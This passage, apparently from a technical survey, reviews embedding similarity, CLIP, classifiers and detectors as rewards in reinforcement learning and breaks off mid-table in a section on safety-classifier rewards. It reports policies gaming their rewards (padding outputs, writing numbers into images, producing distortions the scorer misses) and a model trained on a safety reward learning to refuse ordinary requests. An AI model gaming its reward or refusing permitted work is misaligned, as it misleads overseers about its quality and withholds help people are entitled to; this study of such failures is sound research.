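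A sentence embedding is simpler because it represents the whole text as one list of numbers. The developer can compare two answers with a single cosine similarity and compute the reference's embedding in advance. But the list is the same length for every text, so it has less room for each detail of a long answer.

Neither method clearly improves on counting matching words. In Chang and colleagues' tests on chat answers, BERTScore matched human judgments about as often as BLEU did.

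Researchers have nevertheless continued to train on embedding similarity. *Reinforcement Learning with Semantic Rewards Enables Low-Resource Language Expansion without Alignment Tax* (2026) uses it to extend a language model to languages with little training text, where rewarding exact wording would risk overfitting to the few references. With s for the cosine between the output and the reference, the reward is

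R = 0 if s ≤ τ, and R = (s − τ) / (1 − τ) otherwise.

The threshold τ is the similarity that counts as minimally adequate after a first round of fine-tuning. If τ is 0.6, cosines of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 become rewards of 0, 0.25 and 0.75. Stretching the scale above τ would make no difference under GRPO, which already rescales the rewards in each group. The cutoff would still matter because it removes differences among poor outputs, and those differences are likely to be noise.

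*UniMo* (2026) applies the same idea to a model that describes human movements in words. It trains the model with GRPO, and part of the reward is the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the generated and reference captions.

### Combining similarity with length

Kim and Seo (2024), in *Rethinking the Role of Proxy Rewards in Language Model Alignment*, tested whether a formula that anyone can read could do the work of a trained reward model for chat. Their reward depends on the kind of prompt:

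- Open-ended prompts: R = length × variety × relevance
- Closed-ended prompts: R = variety × F(similarity)

Length is the number of words divided by 100. Variety is the number of distinct three-word sequences in the response divided by the total number, so it falls when the response repeats itself. Relevance is the dot product of the prompt and response embeddings, and similarity is the dot product of the reference and response embeddings. The function F rescales similarity to the same range as the length score.

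The embeddings came from Contriever, a network trained to find documents that match a query. GPT-4 classified the prompts as open-ended, such as how to make a good first impression, or closed-ended, such as what a urologist does. The reward used no preference labels, but they did influence the starting policy in the main experiment, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model that Kim and Seo had fine-tuned on the preferred answers in an Anthropic dataset.

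Kim and Seo trained policies with PPO for up to 5,000 steps on each of two datasets. Every 500 steps, they scored the policy's answers to 805 prompts with both the formula and StarlingRM-34B, a strong reward model they used as ground truth. They computed the rank correlation between the two scores over training. A correlation of 1 means that the reward model's score rose whenever the formula's did.

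| Reward used in training | Anthropic data | AlpacaFarm data |
|---|---|---|
| Length | −0.66 | −0.58 |
| Length × variety | 0.05 | 0.63 |
| Length × variety × relevance | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Full formula | 0.99 | 0.97 |

When length was the only reward, the reward model's score rose for the first 1,000 to 1,500 steps and then fell steadily. An earlier study found that length alone worked well, but its runs lasted at most 400 steps, too few to reach the fall. Relevance alone failed in a similar way, possibly because a response can become very similar to a prompt by restating it.

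The next table compares the resulting policies with ones that Kim and Seo trained with existing reward models. Vicuna-Bench compares each policy with the model it started from, and AlpacaEval compares it with an older OpenAI model. GPT-4 was the judge on both.

| Reward used in training (Anthropic data) | Vicuna-Bench wins (%) | AlpacaEval wins (%) | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 50.0 | 15.9 | 126 |
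| Length | 67.5 | 16.9 | 351 |
| Full formula | 76.9 | 23.4 | 243 |
| OpenAssistant reward model | 61.3 | 19.1 | 186 |
| UltraRM-13B | 73.8 | 28.0 | 213 |
| StarlingRM-34B | 79.4 | 29.1 | 220 |

The formula clearly beat the weakest of these reward models. It led UltraRM by three points on Vicuna-Bench, but that test has only 80 questions, so the gap is well within the noise. UltraRM led by almost five points on the 805 questions of AlpacaEval, while the formula led on the AlpacaFarm data, 37.2% to 34.1%. StarlingRM had the highest win rate in all three of these comparisons, as one would expect of a much larger model. On MT-Bench, the formula and StarlingRM scored about the same, at 4.4 and 4.3 out of 10.

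The formula preserved other abilities better than the reward models did. Kim and Seo tested the AlpacaFarm policies on 119 unrelated tasks, using ROUGE-L to compare the answers with references. Training on the full formula left the starting policy's score unchanged at 34.9, while training on UltraRM lowered it to 28.8 and training on StarlingRM halved it to 17.3. Without the separate rule for closed-ended prompts, the formula's score fell to 22.6, so rewarding similarity to a reference helped on those prompts by discouraging long answers to questions that needed short ones.

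The formula would have looked like a poor reward model on RewardBench, a standard test of how often a scorer picks the better of two answers. It was right 59.5% of the time, compared with 70.6% for UltraRM and 85.1% for StarlingRM. Without the closed-ended rule, it was right 45.4% of the time, which is worse than guessing, but the policy trained with that version on AlpacaFarm had a 41.5% win rate on AlpacaEval.

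All of these results depend on automatic judges that favor long answers. Training on length alone raised the Vicuna-Bench win rate by 17.5 points, even though StarlingRM's score fell for most of that run. The models are also old. When Kim and Seo applied the formula to Vicuna, a stronger 2023 chat model, it raised the AlpacaEval win rate by only 5 to 6 points. Scores stopped improving after about 5,000 steps for the 7-billion-parameter version and 2,000 for the 13-billion one, then fluctuated without collapsing.

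### Padding outputs to match more of the reference

In two papers from 2026, policies exploited similarity scores in the way BERTScore's formula suggests. Both scores rewarded matches with a reference and penalized everything else too little, though neither used embeddings.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, trained language models to critique two answers and then pick the better one. Since a random pick is right half the time, they added a reward for writing the same critiques as a human annotator. A second language model extracted the points from both sets of critiques and measured how well they matched. When the measure was recall, the share of the human's points that the trained model had also made, the trained model learned to write too many critiques. Its training reward rose while its benchmark results fell.

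Recall had looked like the best option before training. The researchers had labelled 49 critiques as sound or unsound and checked how often each measure agreed with the labels. When Gemini 2.5 Pro compared all points, recall agreed with the labels on 46 critiques and F1 on 42. No policy had yet adapted these critiques to the measure, so padding was not a problem. The researchers switched to F1, which also counts the share of the policy's points that match. In long runs the policy then learned to repeat identical critiques, and the researchers had to instruct the comparing model to check for repetition first.

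In *AffectGPT-RL*, Lian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to name the emotions of people in videos. Its answers can use any words, so the reward groups synonyms using emotion wheels, which are diagrams that arrange emotions by family. Synonyms don't affect the score, but each additional word is another chance to match the reference, and the model learned to list large numbers of emotion words.

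The researchers tried three penalties. With m emotion words in the output and k in the reference, they multiplied the reward by one of the following factors whenever m was larger than k:

- 1 / (m − k + 1)
- k / m
- log k / log m

For a reference of two words and an output of six, the penalty factors are 0.20, 0.33 and 0.39. All three penalties stopped the long lists. The benchmark score was 68.4 without a penalty and between 67.6 and 68.1 with one. Since the benchmark uses the same kind of metric as the reward, the padding may have added some of the points that the penalties removed.

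Jiang and colleagues' keyword reward failed in the same way until they divided by the length of the longer keyword list. Developers who use this type of score should check that adding material to an output can lower the score.

### CLIP as a reward for simulated robots

Embedding similarity has a second use, in which no reference answer exists. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, consists of an image network and a text network whose embeddings share the same space. Its training takes a batch of images with their captions and makes each image more similar to its own caption than to the others. With vᵢ for the embedding of image i, wⱼ for that of caption j (both scaled to length 1) and κ for a constant called the temperature, training maximises

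exp(vᵢ · wᵢ / κ) / Σⱼ exp(vᵢ · wⱼ / κ),

along with the same expression with images and captions exchanged. The other captions in a batch mostly describe quite different scenes, so CLIP seldom needs to register a small difference in wording to do well.

*Vision-Language Models Are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning* (Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues, 2023) used an unmodified CLIP to train policies that control simulated bodies. The simulator rendered an image at every time step, and the reward was the cosine similarity between CLIP's embeddings of the image and of a sentence such as "a humanoid robot kneeling".

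Much of an image's embedding reflects things unrelated to the goal, such as the background. Rocamonde and colleagues therefore added an optional correction, called goal-baseline regularisation, which uses a second sentence describing the scene without the goal ("a humanoid robot"). Let s, g and b be the embeddings of the image, the goal and this baseline, each scaled to length 1. Let proj(s) be the point closest to s on the line through b and g. The reward is

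R(s) = 1 − ½ · ‖α · proj(s) + (1 − α) · s − g‖².

When α is 0, this simplifies to s · g, the ordinary cosine. When α is 1, the reward depends only on the position along the line. If proj(s) lies a fraction t of the way from the baseline to the goal, the reward is 1 − ½ · (1 − t)² · ‖g − b‖², which is highest at t = 1. Between 0 and 1, α sets how much of the unrelated information to remove.

The main experiments used a humanoid body and eight poses, with the first prompt the researchers tried for each pose and no correction (α = 0). One author watched 100 attempts per pose and counted an attempt as successful if the body held the pose for at least half the time.

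| Pose | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Kneeling, lotus position, standing up, arms raised, splits | 100% each |
| Hands on hips | 64% |
| Arms crossed | 0% |
| Standing on one leg | 0% |

Rocamonde and colleagues suggest that standing on one leg may be physically impossible for this body, which has round feet. They attribute the failures with hands and arms to CLIP, because those poses look much like ordinary standing. The goal-baseline correction did not help with any of the three poses.

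Success depended on making the simulation look like the photographs CLIP was trained on. With the simulator's original colours and camera, kneeling succeeded in 36% of attempts. More realistic textures raised this to 91%, and a better camera position raised it to 100%. The researchers saw the same effect in MountainCar, a simple test in which a car must climb a hill. They could not train a successful policy on the standard drawing, but with a textured mountain and car, the policy succeeded every time for most values of α.

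The size of CLIP mattered just as much. The humanoid learned to kneel in 100% of attempts with the largest version publicly available at the time, but in none with any of three smaller versions.

### Checking the reward against human labels

Training a policy is an expensive way to find out whether a reward works, so Rocamonde and colleagues also measured the reward directly. They collected images from training runs, and one of the authors labelled each as showing the goal or not. They then computed the EPIC distance, a measure of how much two reward functions differ in ways that could change the best policy. For a reward that depends only on the state reached, it is

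D = √((1 − ρ) / 2),

where ρ is the correlation between the CLIP reward and the labels (1 for the goal and 0 otherwise). A perfect correlation gives a distance of 0, and no correlation gives 0.71.

The distance shrank roughly in proportion to the logarithm of CLIP's size, but the success rate stayed at 0% for three sizes and then jumped to 100%. One could therefore use the labels to tell which of two CLIP models was the better reward, but not whether either was good enough to train on.

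In *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards*, Baumli, Baveja and colleagues (2023) also used CLIP without modification, but turned its similarities into a yes-or-no reward. They used the formula from CLIP's training to calculate the probability that an image matched the intended goal rather than one of a fixed set of other goals, and gave a reward of 1 if this probability exceeded a threshold. CLIP then only has to distinguish the goal from plausible alternatives, which is much closer to what it learned to do.

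Baumli and colleagues used CLIP as the reward to train agents to find and move objects in a simulated house and to open apps on a simulated phone. Scaling CLIP from 200 million to 1.4 billion parameters made the reward more accurate on recorded attempts and improved the agents trained on it. The wording of the goal also had a large effect. Describing the result ("Screenshot of [TASK] on Android") worked better than giving an order ("Open [TASK]"), probably because photo captions rarely contain orders. The true reward was consistently below the CLIP reward, but within the researchers' training budget it did not fall as the CLIP reward rose.

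### Negation, word order and small edits

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*, tested what happens when an instruction and the behaviour no longer match. They used video games and took CLIP and a related video model that they had fine-tuned on expert play. Starting from recordings that correctly followed an instruction, they altered one side of each pair:

- They put "do not" in front of the instruction, or reversed the recording.
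- They joined two instructions and two recordings, then swapped the order on one side.
- They joined two instructions but kept only the first recording.

In every case the similarity stayed high even though the behaviour no longer fulfilled the instruction. An agent rewarded by such a score can do half of a task, or do the steps in the wrong order, and still get most of the reward. The test covers only CLIP-style models. Sentence embeddings from newer language models may handle negation better, which a developer can check by making the same alterations to a few hundred reference answers.

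CLIP similarity can also be insensitive to changes in numbers and colours. In *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) built a large set of altered image captions, changing a colour, number, size or position in some and reordering or replacing sentences in others. They ranked the alterations by how far each lowered CLIP's similarity to the image, then used the quarter with the largest drop and the quarter with the smallest to train separate small scoring heads on a different, frozen model with 4 billion parameters. On the main categories of a public benchmark, the head trained on the smallest drops judged 61.5% of pairs correctly, compared with 63.1% for the head trained on the largest. The alterations that barely changed CLIP similarity were therefore nearly as useful for training as those that changed it most.

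Part of the explanation is that CLIP's text network cuts off its input after 77 tokens, while the captions in this dataset average about 200. An edit after the cutoff cannot change the score. CLIP can therefore compare an image with a short description of a goal, but it cannot check it against a whole paragraph. *UniMo*'s text-to-text reward would have the same limit if its captions were long.

Li and colleagues also used CLIP to pick the best of 12 images from an image generator. They wrote 160 difficult prompts about objects, counts, colours and positions, and checked the results with an object detector. A randomly chosen image passed 76.5% of the time, and a perfect selector would have reached 95.6%. Selecting by CLIP similarity gained 3.0 points over random choice. A head trained on 3,000 pairs labelled by the detector gained 5.4 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.5 to 10.3,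 so CLIP's smaller gain may be noise. Developers also train image generators against scorers built on CLIP, but they usually fit the scorers to human choices first.

### Why false positives do more damage

Cosine similarity mainly produces false positives (rewards for behaviour that does not deserve them) rather than false negatives (missing rewards for behaviour that does), since anything that resembles the goal gets a high score. Huang and colleagues studied how false positives affect learning in three games where the true reward is rare. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the agent first has to fetch a key, agents received rewards from their CLIP-based method for falling off cliffs.

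They also built artificial rewards to compare the two kinds of error. One was correct except that it left out some of the deserved rewards. The other gave every deserved reward but also gave a small one-time bonus of 0.1 in places that did not deserve one. The agents did worse with the undeserved bonuses. The comparison isn't quite even, because the researchers removed x% of the deserved rewards but added bonuses to x% of the whole map, which created many more errors.

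Theory supports the same conclusion. Huang and colleagues treat the extra reward as an estimate of how much true reward is still to come. Existing results bound the harm from an estimate that is never too high. One overestimate can break that guarantee, because the agent proceeds as if it had completed a step that it will have to go back and repeat. The solution to the KL-penalised objective shows the asymmetry more simply. A few overrated outputs can come to make up almost everything the policy produces. If the proxy underrates 1% of the good outputs, those outputs disappear and the rest take their place, so underrating an output is a serious loss only when there are few other good ones.

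This is a reason to prefer a pessimistic proxy, one that on average scores outputs below their true worth, to an optimistic one. Huang and colleagues made their reward more pessimistic in two ways. First, they gathered examples of correctly completed instructions and set a threshold q that a chosen share of these examples would pass. The agent received a reward of 1 the first time its similarity reached q, and nothing for staying there. Second, they subtracted p, the fraction of time in the previous round of play for which that instruction had appeared complete:

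R = max(1[similarity ≥ q] − p, 0),

where 1[…] is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. An instruction that seems to be fulfilled constantly, whatever the agent does, then earns very little.

The table shows the results for a CLIP-based reward that is computed from single images. Each row adds a different reward to the game's own reward. The novelty reward, which doesn't use CLIP, is higher when the agent reaches unfamiliar situations. Higher scores are better.

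| Added reward | Montezuma's Revenge | Minigrid | Crafter |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.151 | 24.9 | 16.8 |
| CLIP similarity | 0.142 | 12.4 | 9.4 |
| CLIP, one-time | 0.137 | 31.2 | 10.7 |
| CLIP, one-time, minus p | 0.162 | 37.5 | 8.0 |
| Novelty | 0.174 | 55.5 | 19.7 |
| Novelty + CLIP similarity | 0.176 | 17.3 | 10.4 |
| Novelty + CLIP, one-time, minus p | 0.267 | 57.7 | 11.0 |

Uncorrected similarity was worse than no added reward in all three games, even though the researchers had fine-tuned CLIP on each game. The one-time threshold produced most of the improvement in Minigrid, a maze game. For a developer choosing a reward, the relevant baseline is novelty alone. Compared with that baseline, the corrected CLIP reward (last row) raised the score a lot in *Montezuma's Revenge*, made no measurable difference in Minigrid, and lowered the score by almost half in Crafter, a survival game.

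Rocamonde and colleagues succeeded using uncorrected similarity as the reward at every time step. Their tasks were easier in one important respect, because each goal was a single pose visible in one image. A body that is almost kneeling is usually on its way to kneeling, so rewarding a near miss guides the agent toward the goal. In a game that requires a sequence of steps, a near miss may not lead to the goal.

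### Fine-tuned CLIP and token probabilities

The results from 2023 and 2024 relied on CLIP models that developers can now either improve or replace. Koussios, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing VLM Reward Models Through Structure-Aware Fine-Tuning*, improve them using facts about the task that require no labels. In CartPole, where the policy balances a pole on a cart, a mirror image of the scene should earn the same reward and an upside-down image should not. One of their two methods fine-tunes CLIP so that its rewards vary little across changes like mirroring and a lot across changes like turning the scene upside down. The other makes changes in reward proportional to changes in state, so that a small movement can't cause a sudden jump in reward. Both methods adjust about 180,000 parameters, or 0.2% of the model.

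The EPIC distances to the true reward fell in all four tasks. The last two columns convert them to correlations with the formula above.

| Task | Distance before | Distance after | Correlation before | Correlation after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 0.43 | 0.28 | 0.63 | 0.85 |
| MountainCar | 0.31 | 0.23 | 0.81 | 0.89 |
| Reaching with a robot arm | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| Turning a cube in a robot hand | 0.30 | 0.26 | 0.82 | 0.86 |

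The policies also learned faster. Koussios and colleagues needed between 670 comparisons of attempts (MountainCar) and about 13,500 (reaching) to match them by fine-tuning CLIP. These savings don't apply directly to an off-the-shelf CLIP, because they had first trained their small CLIP model on the true reward until it could partly solve each task. The method removes noise from an existing signal, and they report that it cannot correct a model whose interpretation of the scene is entirely wrong.

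*TOPReward* (2026) replaces embeddings with a general vision-language model, which processes the video of a robot's attempt together with the instruction. The prompt asks whether the robot has completed the instruction, and the reward is the probability that the model assigns to the answer "True". CLIP compresses the picture and the sentence separately and compares only the results, whereas a model that processes both at once can, in principle, account for a "not" or the order of two steps. The reward is sensitive to the prompt's wording and format. "True" separated successes from failures more clearly than the other answer words tested, and adding the formatting normally used with chat models could make the reward substantially worse.

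## Ready-made classifiers and detectors as rewards

Embedding similarity needs a target, such as a reference answer or a sentence describing the goal, but a classifier's target is built in. Its makers chose a category, such as "toxic", "positive" or "dog", and trained a network on labelled examples to recognise it. A developer who wants more or less of that category in a policy's outputs can use the network's score as a reward without collecting new data.

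### Turning a classification into a reward

A classifier returns a probability for each category. The simplest reward is that probability, or one minus it if the category is undesirable. For example, when a policy is trained to write positive film reviews, a review that a sentiment classifier rates 90% likely to be positive gets a reward of 0.9. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (Kim and Kumar, 2026) uses OpenAI's moderation service, which scores a text for several kinds of harm. The reward for an answer is one minus its highest score, so an answer with scores of 0.02, 0.05 and 0.30 gets 0.70. A developer can also use only the classifier's verdict and give 1 for "safe" and 0 for anything else.

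An object detector returns a list of boxes, each with a label and a confidence, and a rule compares the list with the prompt. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Flow-GRPO*, reward an image for containing the right number of objects with

r = 1 − |N_found − N_asked| / N_asked.

An image with three bicycles earns a reward of 0.75 when the prompt asks for four. If the count is right, the rest of the reward depends on colour or position. For written signs, the reward uses software that reads text in images and is r = max(1 − e/N, 0), where e is the number of single-character edits needed to correct the text and N is the number of characters requested. A sign with "OPFN" instead of "OPEN" also earns 0.75.

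A classifier's probability measures how certain the classification is, not how strongly the output has the property. Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) make this point about Perspective API, a widely used toxicity classifier, in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*. A text that scores 0.7 is more likely to be toxic than one that scores 0.5, but it isn't necessarily more offensive. GRPO rescales scores within each group, so if eight harmless answers scored between 0.001 and 0.004, it would still push the policy at full strength towards the lowest-scoring one. A yes-or-no verdict avoids this problem, but it gives all the answers in many groups the same score.

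### Why accuracy on real data does not carry over

Part of the problem is that as toxic outputs become rarer, false positives make up more of what a classifier flags. Suppose a toxicity classifier flags 90% of toxic texts and 2% of harmless ones. If 20% of a policy's outputs are toxic, then 92% of the flagged outputs are toxic. Once training has cut the share of toxic outputs to 0.5%, only 18% of the flagged outputs are toxic, so further optimisation mainly removes harmless text. The real situation is probably worse, because training first removes the toxic outputs that the classifier recognises and leaves those it misses.

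Accuracy also falls as outputs move away from the classifier's training examples. The GenEval benchmark uses an object detector to check whether a generated image has the objects, counts, colours and positions specified in the prompt. The detector was trained on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs. When the benchmark came out, *GenEval* (2023) reported that its results agreed with human annotators on 83% of images, close to the 88% agreement between annotators.

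In *GenEval 2*, Kamath, Chang and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison with 23,226 human judgments of images from eight generators. The benchmark's score for Stable Diffusion 2.1, from 2022, was 44.8%, close to the human score of 42.5%. Its score for Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, from 2025, was 75.4%, well below the human score of 93.1%. The benchmark also ranked the generator Bagel (78.8%) above Gemini, while people ranked Bagel (87.7%) below it. In one example, the detector labelled Bagel's dining table a bench; dining tables in COCO usually appear from above with chairs or people around them.

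*EPIC* (2026) provides further evidence of this. It had GPT-5.5 review images that GenEval had marked wrong, and the two disagreed in every category of the benchmark, including colour, counting and position.

These errors are pessimistic, so they are less dangerous than optimistic ones, but they can still distort training. If an unusual but correct table gets no reward, training pushes the policy toward tables that look like the ones in COCO's photographs.

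### Training image generators with a detector

The best result for this kind of reward comes from Liu and colleagues, who trained the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. The model normally turns random noise into a picture without adding randomness along the way, but GRPO needs randomness during generation. They therefore added noise at each step and adjusted the formula to keep the overall distribution of images the same. The detector reward raised the GenEval score from 63% to 95%, and the text-reading reward raised the accuracy of text in the images from 59% to 92%. Four automatic measures of image quality, computed on a separate set of prompts, barely changed.

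The KL penalty was essential to this. A suitable penalty prevented the drop in image quality seen without one, and the policy still reached the same reward, although training took longer. Liu and colleagues conclude that the penalty does more than early stopping would. Gao and colleagues had found no such benefit for language models, so the penalty's value seems to depend on the setting.

Both headline figures come from the same scorers that supplied the rewards, and the quality measures were automatic too. In *The Image as Its Own Reward*, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2025) instead had people compare images from Stable Diffusion 3 before and after training with Flow-GRPO. The raters judged that training on the text-reading reward made images match the prompts better but left them less attractive and lower in quality. Training on PickScore, a reward model trained on human choices between images,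 made them more attractive but also lowered their quality. Mao and colleagues were promoting a competing method, but their result is a reason to doubt that automatic quality measures catch every loss.

Their remedy for the text-reading reward needs no trained reward model:

R = λ · (text score) + (1 − λ) · (CLIP similarity to a good reference image).

Raters thought the resulting images looked better than Flow-GRPO's in 85.3% of comparisons. The reference images came from Qwen-Image, a much stronger generator, so the policy was partly learning to imitate a better model. BLEU rewards benefit in the same way when a strong language model writes the references.

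### Images that satisfy the scorer

Policies can also learn to produce images that a scorer misjudges. *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (2023), which introduced an early algorithm called DDPO, has a well-known example. The reward was the similarity between the prompt and a description of the generated image by LLaVA, a vision-language model. For prompts that asked for a certain number of animals, the policy learned to write the number into the picture instead of drawing that many animals, and LLaVA's descriptions then contained the right number. Another experiment rewarded images that were hard to compress, and the policy ended up producing pure noise.

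*Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Kao and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough study of such failures. The researchers trained Janus-Pro-1B, a 1-billion-parameter image generator, for about 3,000 steps on each of four rewards: Grounding DINO, an off-the-shelf object detector; HPS, a trained reward model; an alignment scorer, which is a vision-language model that its makers fine-tuned to judge whether an image matches its prompt; and a combination of Grounding DINO and HPS.

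| Reward | What improved | What got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Grounding DINO | Its own score | Preference, aesthetic and quality scores; scenes became simpler and less varied |
| Alignment scorer | Its own score | The same as for Grounding DINO |
| HPS | HPS and aesthetic scores | Scores for matching the prompt; colours became oversaturated |
| Grounding DINO + HPS | Both kinds of score, moderately | Colours still became oversaturated |

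Training on HPS was the least stable, and scores started to collapse soon after 1,200 steps. None of the rewards consistently improved three broader measures, PickScore, VQAScore and UnifiedReward.

Distorted objects appeared under all four. Hong and colleagues show warped tennis rackets, duplicated limbs, objects with overlapping outlines, and a human body merged with a bear's head. A detector reward allows such distortions because a warped racket loses no reward if the detector still recognises it as a racket.

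### A test on 202 pairs of images

Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of images to test whether existing scorers penalise such faults. Both images in a pair came from the same prompt, but human annotators had judged one free of visible faults and the other faulty. A scorer earned 1 point for giving the better image the higher score and half a point for a tie, and its accuracy is the average over all pairs. One minus the accuracy is the selection error, the probability that a proxy gives the higher score to the worse of two outputs.

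| Scorer | Type | Right | Tied | Wrong | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArtifactReward | Vision-language model with a tuned prompt | 161 | 2 | 39 | 0.80 |
| ImageReward | Trained reward model | 133 | 7 | 62 | 0.68 |
| UnifiedReward | Trained reward model | 86 | 92 | 24 | 0.65 |
| Grounding DINO | Object detector | 46 | 143 | 13 | 0.58 |
| Alignment scorer | Fine-tuned vision-language model | 39 | 149 | 14 | 0.56 |
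| HPS | Trained reward model | 108 | 0 | 94 | 0.53 |
| DeQA | Image-quality scorer | 104 | 0 | 98 | 0.51 |
| Aesthetic Score | Aesthetic scorer | 84 | 0 | 118 | 0.42 |
| MANIQA | Image-quality scorer | 80 | 0 | 122 | 0.39 |

Scorers trained on human preferences still often preferred the faulty image. With 202 pairs, the standard error is about 3.5 points, so HPS's accuracy was indistinguishable from chance. ImageReward, the best of the existing scorers, preferred the faulty image in almost a third of the pairs.

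Accuracy alone does not show whether a scorer is insensitive to faults or prefers them, and the difference matters for training. Grounding DINO gave different scores in only 59 pairs, and it was right in 46 of them, or 78%. It is mostly insensitive to distortion, so training on it would do little to encourage or discourage distortion. The aesthetic scorer and MANIQA preferred the faulty image significantly more often than chance, so training on them could encourage faults.

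ArtifactReward is Hong and colleagues' own scorer. It asks Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a general vision-language model, whether the image contains unrealistic artifacts. With p_yes and p_no for the probabilities of the two answers, the reward is

R = p_no / (p_yes + p_no).

If the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.2 and "no" 0.6, the reward is 0.75.

The researchers started with a one-line question and improved it automatically, using about 200 labelled examples. In each round, a language model explained the current prompt's errors and proposed new wordings. The wordings that best matched the labels went on to the next round. The final prompt lists things to look for, such as irregular lighting and badly blended objects, and excludes deliberate artistic styles.

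ArtifactReward is therefore not quite training-free, because its prompt was chosen using labels for this task, although its network is unchanged. The accuracy of 0.80 may also be an overestimate, because the paper does not clearly separate the examples used for tuning from the pairs used for testing.

### Adding the missing check

The benchmark results are better evidence for ArtifactReward. Hong and colleagues added it to each of the four rewards and repeated the training on both Janus-Pro-1B and Janus-Pro-7B. GPT-4o then rated the realism of the images on the WISE benchmark.

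| Reward | 1B, alone | 1B, with ArtifactReward | 7B, alone | 7B, with ArtifactReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.355 | – | 0.547 | – |
| Grounding DINO | 0.410 | 0.555 | 0.517 | 0.630 |
| Alignment scorer | 0.475 | 0.560 | 0.580 | 0.636 |
| HPS | 0.452 | 0.576 | 0.475 | 0.661 |
| Grounding DINO + HPS | 0.481 | 0.577 | 0.570 | 0.647 |

ArtifactReward improved realism in every case and usually helped the images match their prompts. However, it lowered the aesthetic ratings of the policies trained with HPS, which had produced images with vivid colours that GPT-4o rated highly. GPT-4o is also a prompted vision-language model, so it may share some of ArtifactReward's errors.

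The columns for training without ArtifactReward complicate the paper's account of reward hacking. On the 1B model, all four rewards raised realism above the untrained model's, despite the distortions. On the 7B model, Grounding DINO and HPS lowered realism. A weak generator has so much room for improvement that even a crude reward can help overall, while a stronger one is easier to make worse. Similarly, BLEU improved base language models but made a finished chat model slightly worse.

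Later work uses the same idea for other known faults. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) found that some reward models encouraged garbled text that nobody had asked for, and that policies drifted towards photographic realism even when the prompt specified a cartoon. A prompted vision-language model checks for both during training. It can check for garbled text from a single image, but one image may not show whether the style has shifted, so it compares the policy's image with one that the original generator made from the same prompt. Checks like these only cover faults that someone has already noticed.

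### Toxicity classifiers and text about minorities

With text, researchers found the limits of ready-made classifiers before reinforcement learning on them became common. Welbl and colleagues tried to make a language model with 1.4 billion parameters less toxic in three ways:

- They removed documents with high Perspective scores from its training data.
- They filtered its outputs with a second toxicity classifier.
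- They used a third classifier to steer the model's internal activations as it wrote, a method called PPLM.

The output filter is a mild form of best-of-n. It draws up to four samples and keeps the first with a toxicity score below 0.01, or the lowest-scoring one if none qualifies. Even full best-of-4 sampling has a KL divergence of only 0.64 nats from the original policy, by the formula in Gao and colleagues' paper.

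The methods did very well when judged by Perspective. The researchers sampled 25 continuations for each harmless prompt. The share of prompts with at least one continuation scoring above 0.5 fell from 44% to 5% with the output filter alone, and to 1% with all three methods combined.

Welbl and colleagues then asked people to rate 300 continuations per setting, deliberately including many with high scores. On average, people also found the treated models less toxic, so using the classifiers had helped. But high scores became much less reliable after strong detoxification, when raters judged most of the continuations that Perspective scored above 0.75 to be non-toxic. This is expected because, as toxic outputs become rarer, false positives make up a larger share of the high scores.

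The false alarms followed a pattern. For the model trained on the most strictly filtered data, 30.2% of the continuations scoring above 0.5 contained the word "gay". *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (2021) traces such errors to the classifiers' training data, where mentions of minorities and features of African-American English often appear in texts labelled toxic. A classifier can learn that association and still be accurate on ordinary comments. The output filter's classifier was 96.8% accurate on its own validation set.

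Optimising against such a classifier passes its bias on to the policy. The strictest data filter kept only 22% of the documents, and the resulting model became worse at predicting text in general. Its loss rose more for text about actresses than about actors, and more for text about ethnic minorities than about European Americans. It also rose more for tweets in African-American English than for tweets in a dialect closer to that of white Americans.

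Ordinary quality checks would have missed this. Raters found the treated models' text about as grammatical and comprehensible as before, because they could only judge what the models still wrote. An output filter can also do this damage with little effect on the loss. Welbl and colleagues prove that if a filter accepts every text with probability at least ε, it can raise the loss on a text of n tokens by at most −ln(ε)/n per token. A filter that discarded nine out of ten texts about women would therefore raise the loss on a 100-token text by no more than 0.023 per token. By comparison, filtering the training data raised the loss by 0.17 even on the least toxic documents. To find this kind of bias, a developer has to count how often each topic appears in the outputs before and after optimisation.

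### Safety classifiers and refusal

Current safety classifiers are language models fine-tuned to label a whole conversation, and they are much more capable than the classifiers of 2021. Using them as the only reward leads to a different failure, in which the trained model learns to refuse because refusing is the surest way to give a harmless answer.

The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), from Alibaba's Qwen team, describes training a 4-billion-parameter chat model, Qwen3-4B, with a safety classifier as the reward. The classifier, Qwen3Guard, was trained on 1.19 million examples and labels text "safe", "controversial" or "unsafe". The team trained the chat model with a method related to GRPO. In the first version, the model received a reward of 1 if Qwen3Guard labelled both its reasoning and its answer "safe", and 0 otherwise. To avoid ties, the team left out prompts for which eight sampled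 answers were all safe or all unsafe.

The second version also used a trained reward model for helpfulness, WorldPM. With w for its score, the reward was

- min(−10, w) if the reasoning or the answer was unsafe,
- min(−5, w) if the answer was a refusal, and
- w otherwise.

An answer that WorldPM scores at 3 therefore gets a reward of 3 if it is safe and helpful, −5 if it is a refusal and −10 if it is unsafe. The table shows the results with the model's reasoning mode off. Two other models judged safety, so that the policy could not benefit from errors specific to Qwen3Guard.

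| Reward | Safe, judged by Qwen3-235B (%) | Safe, judged by WildGuard (%) | Refusals (%) | Wins on Arena-Hard (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 47.5 | 64.7 | 12.9 | 9.5 |
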